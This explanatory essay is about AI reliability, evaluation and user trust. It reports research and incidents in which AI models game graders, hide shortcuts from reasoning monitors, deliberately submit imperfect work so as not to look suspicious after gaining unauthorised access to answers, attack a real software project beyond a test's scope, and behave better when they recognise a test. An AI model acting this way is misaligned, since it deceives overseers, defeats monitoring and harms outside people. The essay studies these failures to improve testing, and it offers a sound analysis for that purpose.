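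Still, a developer who trains a model on users' ratings, or judges it by how often users return, will tend to reward the supportive version. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model this way, but something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

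### Learning what the grader wants

Automatic grading avoids the vanity of human raters, but a model can still learn to produce whatever the grading program rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its RL training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever it expected the grading program to reward.

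These two motives are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that set the motives in conflict. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers didn't state the preferences in a prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

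Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could keep its promises, and did so 91% of the time when the documents said honesty would be rewarded. But its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, even though the first set of documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

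The researchers found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or developers. When the documents instead described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences, the results changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

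The trend varied between tests, and it comes from one training run of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers studied versions without safety training, so the results don't show how the finished model behaved. But they expect further RL to make the problem worse, because working out what a grader will reward helps with almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like this more common.

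### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. A developer who finds a model planning to cheat might want to penalise it for writing such plans. Google analysed a small training run, which was not part of any released model, to estimate how training affects written reasoning. It looked at how often the model took shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task) and how often the reasoning mentioned them.

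Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

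If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour had improved.

A developer could make the same mistake with a chatbot's ordinary answers. Penalising overconfident phrases, for example, might teach a model to avoid those phrases without improving its ability to detect its own errors. A reward for calibrated confidence avoids this because it depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer was right.

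### What developers ask of a model's manner

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that treat manner as part of honesty. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has, and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something. Anthropic also rules out flattery and even white lies, a habit Ibrahim and colleagues suspect models pick up from people. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which leaves it free to choose what to emphasise and to put it kindly.

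OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its version of February 2025, says that the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. A model may sympathise with a user's reasons for a false belief, but should not change its position just to agree. This is almost exactly what the warm models in Ibrahim's experiment failed to do. The *Model Spec* also ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst:

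1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking gives a model a reason to hedge only when it may be wrong, but it doesn't set a threshold for how doubtful an answer must be. As with abstaining, the right threshold depends on the stakes. If hedging a wrong answer prevents four times as much harm as hedging a right one causes, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 80% sure. Applying the standard therefore requires a judgement about the stakes and a good estimate of the chance of being right, and a written rule can't supply either.

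### From a written standard to a trained character

Developers try to turn such standards into behaviour through character training, which shapes how a model responds across many situations rather than teaching it particular facts. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from role-play, in which a model pretends to be someone else. Companies don't publish all the details of their methods, but Anthropic outlined one in 2024. The model writes messages a user might send that relate to a desired trait, such as telling people the truth rather than what they want to hear. It is then shown a description of the trait, writes several replies to each message, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. A second model learns from these rankings and supplies the reward for training the first model further.

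In character training, the reward comes from a written description rather than from users' approval, so flattering the user doesn't automatically earn a higher score. The description can include both warmth and candour, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone. But the model ranks its own replies, and it may rank a confident falsehood first if it can't detect the error. Character training can encourage a model to express the uncertainty it can detect, but the model still needs some other way to detect its errors.

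Some evidence suggests that character training changes more than a model's vocabulary. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small open models eleven characters, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. The new characters affected which traits the models chose to express, and they held up better than a simple instruction when users tried to talk the models out of them. The models' scores on common ability tests hardly changed.

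That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because the warm models in Ibrahim's experiment also did well on common ability tests. To find out whether a caring character has made a model less accurate, researchers would need to test it with questions from users who are sad or hold mistaken beliefs. A character that holds up against hostile prompts in conversation also may not determine what the model does during a task when a shortcut would earn a higher score.

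Published standards don't guarantee good conduct either. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o about two months after publishing a *Model Spec* that told its models not to flatter. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite research in which training against misconduct carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

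None of this shows that character training fails in general. The o3 versions that broke their promises had no safety training, and a few bad cases can't show how often a finished model misbehaves. Højmark's method offers a more direct test. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a finished chatbot on documents saying that its graders reward candour and another on documents saying that they reward flattery, then ask both for an opinion on a user's bad business plan. If character training had made the chatbot candid, both copies should point out the plan's flaws.

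## Do good test results show that a model will be reliable in use?

Suppose a developer shows a finished chatbot 300 bad business plans, and it points out the flaws in every one. That is a good result, but a chatbot that fails nearly 1% of the time could still achieve it. A popular chatbot may answer ten million questions a day, so at that rate it would fail nearly 100,000 times a day.

### What a perfect record supports

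If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 tests. Systems that fail more often are even less likely to pass them all. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

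To get a rule for any number of tests, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate supported | Failures allowed in ten million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1% | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | up to 10,000 |
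| 300,000 | below 0.001% | up to 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A tester who sees one failure needs about 470 tests, rather than 300, to support a failure rate below 1%. Testing many versions also weakens the evidence. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300 tests by luck.

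Like the guarantees from conformal risk control, the rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of question that makes up 5% of real use, and the system fails on a fifth of those questions. These failures add one percentage point to the overall failure rate, and more tests of the other kinds would not reveal them. This is roughly how warm models could pass standard ability tests and still make more mistakes with sad users.

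Testers also have to notice the failures. If a grader misses half of them, 300 tests with no recorded failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2%.

### Right once and right every time

A test score is usually an average over single attempts, which can hide inconsistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. They used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it tried each variant in a group four times.

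| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

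The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Opus 5.5 is about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29 points behind on all 16. Each of the top five got at least one try right in every group of 16, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

If a model had a separate 3% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly drops when it has to answer each question correctly four times, so it must get about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right nearly every time. Repeating a question therefore reveals less than asking a new one, so 300 tries at the same few questions don't count as 300 independent tests.

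Success on one question was also a poor guide to success on its close variants. Among the top 12 models, most groups of four variants with any errors had them on only one variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while errors on the other three were rare. A tester using only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task. Checking an answer with another company's model might have produced the same wrong answer.

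These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People might not get 16 answers in a row right either. They got 91% of the original questions right on a single attempt, but the researchers didn't test them on repeats or variants.

But the difference between the columns matters for long tasks. If an agent has a separate 1% chance of ruining a 50-step task at each step, it will finish only about 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also cite research that found agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

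### The tested model and the product

A model can be much less reliable at one setting than at another. On mathematics and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all 16 tries in 97.5% of groups at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. A high-effort score is therefore poor evidence of how reliable an app will be if it runs the model at low effort to save money. The models had no search engine or calculator, so a product with those tools could do better than the models did in the test.

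A dispute over voting information shows how hard it can be to tell which system a test's results apply to. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR story published shortly before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) covered a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools that Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

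According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates varied widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

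Anthropic objected that part of the test used Claude's developer interface, which other companies use to build on the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface's answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the comparison. With 50 questions on each side, a gap between error rates of 33% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

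Each side has a point, because Claude has no single error rate. Voters who use Anthropic's app get the model with that app's instructions, tools and safeguards, while another company's app may combine the same model with different ones. Testing through the developer interface could therefore be wrong for Anthropic's app but reasonable for the other company's. Meta made a similar objection to an earlier election test that used developer interfaces. According to a Las Vegas Sun article by the people who ran that test, a Meta spokesperson said Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public wouldn't use it for such questions.

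NPR also ran its own test, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini offered lists. A test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded five successes. OpenAI objected that NPR's test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the result is used as a failure rate, but the test still shows that the refusals were easy to get around.

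Results also vary with the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Yet chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about false foreign narratives, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The tests covered different products and subjects, so together they don't give a general error rate for election questions or show a trend.

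Products also change after a test. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions for handling requests for voting advice. Current error rates may therefore be higher or lower than those measured in October.

### What a model says and what it does

Some tests ask a model what it ought to do, which is cheaper and safer than letting it act. An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why the answers can mislead. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real, unrelated software project. The model had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character.

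Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation where the model could do no real harm. As they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real. But it continued the attack just as often. When the researchers added a note to the model's summary of its earlier work explicitly telling it not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

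Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. But the size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

A model's answer to a question about right conduct is evidence that it can recognise right conduct, but weak evidence that it will act that way during a long task. Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, because people's stated trust often fails to predict how much they rely on a system. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

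These results describe a model under unusual conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with internet access and with some safety filters turned off to find out what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the test ran without the cyber safeguards the company adds to generally released models. The model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Those runs show what the safeguards may have to stop, but the figure doesn't estimate how often a released product would take such actions.

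### When a model recognises a test

AISI also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, while two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. These results may overstate the improvement, because newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs.

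If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good results don't show how it would behave otherwise. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of the passes are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. By the rule of three, 30 passes support a failure rate below about 10% in such situations, whereas 300 would support one below 1%. If the model recognised every test, passing more of them would provide no evidence about that failure rate.

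Nobody knows how much of the newer models' improvement comes from test awareness. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that or better training made the models behave better. Researchers can't measure test awareness precisely, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the scenarios were for, it identified them as tests of conduct in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have raised that figure, since asking about a purpose suggests that there is one.

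Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, because a model that correctly concludes that its targets are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence. The July incident supports their view, because Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks a situation is simulated is dangerous if it can mistake a real situation for a simulation. So when a model suspects that it is in a simulation or test, a good result loses much of its value, but a bad result often remains informative.

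### Getting better evidence

Developers can address these problems with broader tests. They can repeat questions, vary the wording, include distressed or mistaken users, and let agents finish long tasks. They can also penalise wrong answers, because a test that counts only right ones rewards guessing. Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them, and Kelly and colleagues withheld 432 of their 544 questions. In AISI's 100 scenarios, six of the eight models sometimes attempted such attacks, which a single incident couldn't have shown.

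A model can earn a high score by cheating, without the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers learn more if they examine how it reached its score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Testers can also search deliberately for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. They find weaknesses faster this way but don't learn how common those weaknesses are.

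Even a broad test can miss failures that occur only in rare circumstances. In an earlier study, AISI found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging research, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrealistic tests because the developer observes real use. It also covers far more cases. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 300 tests, but would happen about 100 times a day in a system with ten million daily uses. But failures found this way affect real people. A developer can limit the damage by releasing the system to a small group first.

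Monitoring works only if someone recognises the failures. A voter who misses a deadline may complain, but a patient who takes a slightly wrong dose may never find out. Automatic monitors can miss problems too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning wrongly justified its actions.

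Even a large search of records can miss serious incidents. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident from January, which the company found in August. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious. These records came from testing and training, but a search of customers' conversations could have similar gaps.

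Outside evaluators address a different weakness, which is that a developer can choose favourable tests and not report bad results. Even a careful developer may have blind spots about its own product. For example, Kelly and most of his colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and they used a Gemini model to grade an exam on which Gemini models were tested. They had a Claude model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% as possibly right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came first, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but an independent grader would be more reassuring.

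Using an independent evaluator doesn't prevent a model from recognising a test, and such evaluators depend on developers for access. AISI could read the models' full written reasoning, which companies often withhold. It also shared findings with Anthropic during the investigation, and a few researchers at both organisations could read the unedited records. The two organisations published separate assessments, and AISI is giving the records to METR, another evaluation organisation, for an independent review. Anthropic and the nonprofit could help settle the dispute over voting information in a similar way, by putting the same questions to Claude's app and its developer interface on the same day and publishing both sets of answers.

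## If a system is reliable, do people still need cues to use it well?

There are two main objections to relying on design alone, and each has a good reply. The first is that users see only text in a chat window, so they can't tell a reliable model from a worse one that writes equally well. Even if a developer has tested a model thoroughly, monitored it after release and let independent evaluators confirm that it seldom fails, users may trust it too little, or trust the worse one too much. The second is that users who do learn to depend on a reliable model may stop looking for the errors it still makes.

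### What users see instead of reliability

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes how people judge something they can't observe. (This is Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft Research, not the Liao who studied the chatty health assistant with Sundar.) Its model, MATCH, starts from a system's attributes: its ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process. These are close to Lee and See's performance, purpose and process.

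Users rely on cues because they don't see a system's attributes directly. These cues come from the system's output, information about the system (such as accuracy figures and explanations), and the look and feel of the interface. Even an accuracy figure is only a cue, because a developer calculates it from test questions that may differ from the user's own.

People then use the cues to judge the system, either by weighing the evidence or by applying a rule of thumb. People need rules of thumb, and some are sound, but others have little basis, such as the assumption that a system that explains itself must be competent. People rely on such rules more when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation to weigh the evidence, so a cue that helps an expert may mislead a novice.

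Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer uses it truthfully, without meaning to deceive.
- It reflects one of the system's real attributes.
- It leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as that attribute deserves.

A correctly reported accuracy figure of 95% meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third if users would trust the system just as much at 75%. The Bayes test of a cue, which compares how often the cue accompanies right and wrong answers, covers only the second condition. The third depends on how people react, and the small effects of confidence and source labels show that developers can't assume people will respond to a cue.

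### Cues that are expensive to fake

A dishonest developer can copy any cue that is easy to produce. Liao and Sundar therefore borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, that a signal stays reliable if it is too hard to produce for animals that lack the quality it advertises. They want the industry to favour cues that take substantial effort to produce, such as certification by an established review board, a long record of audits or thorough documentation.

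An expensive cue helps users identify a reliable system only if it costs more for an unreliable one. Suppose an audit costs $1 million per attempt, and a reliable system passes 90% of the time and an unreliable one 10%. Developers who keep trying until they pass will spend an average of about $1.1 million to certify the reliable system and $10 million to certify the unreliable one. If a certificate brings in $3 million of business, only the developer of the reliable system has a reason to apply. A $1 million redesign to make the interface more attractive that brings in the same business would be worth buying for both developers, so users couldn't use it to tell the two systems apart.

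This kind of cue is attractive mainly because it depends on what the developer has built. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that small companies may be unable to afford it, however good their systems are.

### Four ways for a cue to fail

A good cue still has to reach the user. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, adapt a psychological theory of how people judge one another's personalities. In their trustworthiness assessment model, an accurate judgement depends on four things:

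- **Relevance.** The cue has to be related to the system's trustworthiness. A human-like manner isn't, because a developer can give one to any system.
- **Availability.** Users need access to it. The quality of the training data is relevant, but users usually can't inspect it.
- **Detection.** Users have to notice it, which they may not if it sits behind an inconspicuous link.
- **Utilisation.** Users have to interpret it correctly and give it the right weight.

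A citation can pass the first three steps and still fail at the last, utilisation, if a reader treats its presence as proof. Adding information to an interface improves availability but not utilisation, and it can make detection harder.

In the model, trustworthiness also depends on who needs the system. Two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, might both want a tool that recognises melanoma with at least 90% accuracy. A tool that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin meets that standard only for the first patient. A novice may do well to follow a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert would do better without it. A single badge or score could not guide all of these people correctly.

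### Can a track record do the work of cues?

The best reply is that people use most reliable things without such cues. They depend on pocket calculators without confidence labels because calculators keep being right, and a reliable chatbot could earn trust in the same way. People do seem to judge by experience. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than the results of large-scale testing.

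A track record is informative only if the user notices the errors. Suppose someone has read 20 answers without noticing a mistake, and wonders whether the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time or 20%. A user who notices every mistake would see a clean record with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, from the better chatbot and 0.80²⁰, or 1.2%, from the worse one. The record is therefore 31 times as likely with the better chatbot, which is strong evidence. If the user notices only one mistake in five, the visible error rates fall to 1% and 4%, and the probabilities rise to 82% and 44%. A clean record is then only 1.9 times as likely with the better chatbot.

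Friedman and colleagues could count how many errors people caught because they knew which answers were wrong. Records of everyday use lack that information, but Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often users question an answer. They used a language model to classify users' replies in about 98,000 chatbot conversations that people had shared publicly or contributed to a research collection by 2025. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases, and continued without doing either in the rest.

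They may have discovered errors at a lower or higher rate than that. Some users disputed answers that were right, and asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake. But some users who carried on may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it. The data also leave out answers that users didn't reply to.

Scrutiny varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users raised a question or objection in more than 70% of the exchanges. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. A likely reason is that faulty code fails when someone runs it, while a false sentence in an essay looks much like a true one.

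Users also had little to check the answers against. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.3%, a ratio of 24 to 1. Correcting for false matches in their word search lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1, which is still large. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen.

A track record can replace other cues where users can easily notice errors, as they often can with code or directions to a station. It works badly for much medical, legal and historical information, where errors are harder to notice and a clean record may only mean that users missed them. Training a model on human approval could even improve its apparent record without making it more accurate, since such training made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

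Independent testers can compile a better record of a system's answers than any user could. But a user who reads their results is still relying on a cue, one that lay people seem to give too little weight. A record of past answers also can't show which of today's answers is wrong.

### Why people stop watching a reliable machine

The worry that reliability makes people careless is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

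Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for operators to monitor a machine properly after it has worked well for a long time. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, and they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators of the most successful automation, which needs human help least often, may therefore need the most training.

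People can become complacent when they are busy as well as when they are bored. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of later experiments, concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone using a chatbot to get through a busy day's work is in much the same position.

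If users catch fewer errors as a system improves, the improvement can make results worse. The share of answers that are wrong and get past the user is

error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

The catch rates below are invented for illustration.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors the user catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

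Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% makes the outcome slightly worse, because the user has almost stopped checking. Cutting it further to 2% makes the outcome better than it was at 10%.

Such a user may be acting reasonably. Careful checking that catches 60% of errors finds 6 mistakes in 100 answers from the first system, 3 from the second and about 1 from the third. A person might decide that finding 6 mistakes is worth the effort but finding 3 is not. In the second row, the user lets through one extra error in every 200 answers and saves the time it would take to check them all. That may be worthwhile for the user, but less so for a patient or client harmed by the error.

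The table also suggests the best reply to this objection. Users can't miss more errors than the system makes, so inattention can do only limited damage. Here, any system that is wrong less than 4% of the time beats the original arrangement even if nobody checks anything. So a developer who keeps improving a system will eventually more than offset its users' complacency.

This reply assumes that the errors are equally serious and that people use both systems equally often. But people may use a better system more, and for more important matters. If they consulted the 2% system three times as often as the 10% one, 5.4 errors would get through for every 4 before, though they'd also get many more right answers. The reply also leaves out lost skills, which matter when the system is unavailable or can't handle a problem.

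### More confident and less often right

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how people respond to wrong AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

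In the experiments without payment for accuracy, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. Since they could have ignored the advice, it must have led some of them to give up right answers. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

In that experiment, people without the AI or payment got 28% of the questions right, which roughly matched their average confidence. With the AI, people got 10% right, 66 points below their average confidence. The comparison is rough because people also rated their confidence when they had declined to answer, but that could not explain such a large gap.

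The researchers paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, to see whether people would be more careful with something at stake. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the results of the experiment in which every question came with a reminder of this rule. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Group | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
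|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Payment made people with the AI consult it a little less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and improved their accuracy. But they still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with it lost about 6 cents.

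These figures don't show how AI advice affects people in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model. Three stronger models got most of the questions right. The researchers didn't test whether people behave the same way when the advice is usually correct, so the experiments can't show that reliability causes inattention. The experiments do show how few errors people may catch when they know little about a subject and an answer is available. The experiments also had no group whose AI admitted that it didn't know. Training a model to abstain would prevent much of the bad advice, whether or not people became more careful.

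Bad advice doesn't always raise confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which advice that contradicted their own judgement was associated with lower confidence, especially among those who rejected it. The two results may be compatible, because a contradiction can unsettle someone who has already formed a view, while someone with no idea what colour the uniform was may be glad of an answer.

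### Answering before the AI does

If having their own view gives users some protection, a system could require them to answer before it shows them the AI's answer. This changes the order of work rather than the wording of the advice. Several early experiments were encouraging, and *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes three. In one, veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. In another, answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. In the third, it reduced overreliance more than explanations did.

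Spillner and colleagues then got the opposite result. They had about 300 people imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants looked at 15 students' grades and backgrounds and predicted who would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases and wrong in 4. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's before making a final choice.

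Answering first increased overreliance. It multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction by about 1.6, so someone who would otherwise have accepted it half the time would accept it about 61% of the time. It also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study compared with 13.8, or roughly 10 extra seconds per student. Participants were right 73% of the time overall, the same as if they had accepted every prediction.

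The researchers suggest that people who had already put effort into a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Alternatively, some people may have made the same mistake as the AI on their own. With only two options, any two wrong predictions agree, so the AI would have seemed to confirm their error. The result also depends on just four wrong predictions, and participants had nothing at stake. This result is a good reason not to assume that the method works everywhere, but it isn't strong enough to overturn the earlier findings.

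Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer may do little to prevent overreliance when people are only guessing. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people had answered first and the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest.

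Seeing the evidence first may help people form a firmer view. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews, and often had no effect when they came after. But less influence doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because people who ignore an accurate summary miss useful information.

A gentler measure is to show advice only when the user asks for it. Marcoccia and colleagues found little benefit from this. Without payment, people declined to answer 2% of questions when they had to request advice, 1% when it appeared automatically, and about a third when there was no AI.

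### Directing attention to the likely errors

All of these measures require the same effort on every answer, although most of a reliable system's answers don't need it. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. She recommended instead that the machine raise the alarm itself, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

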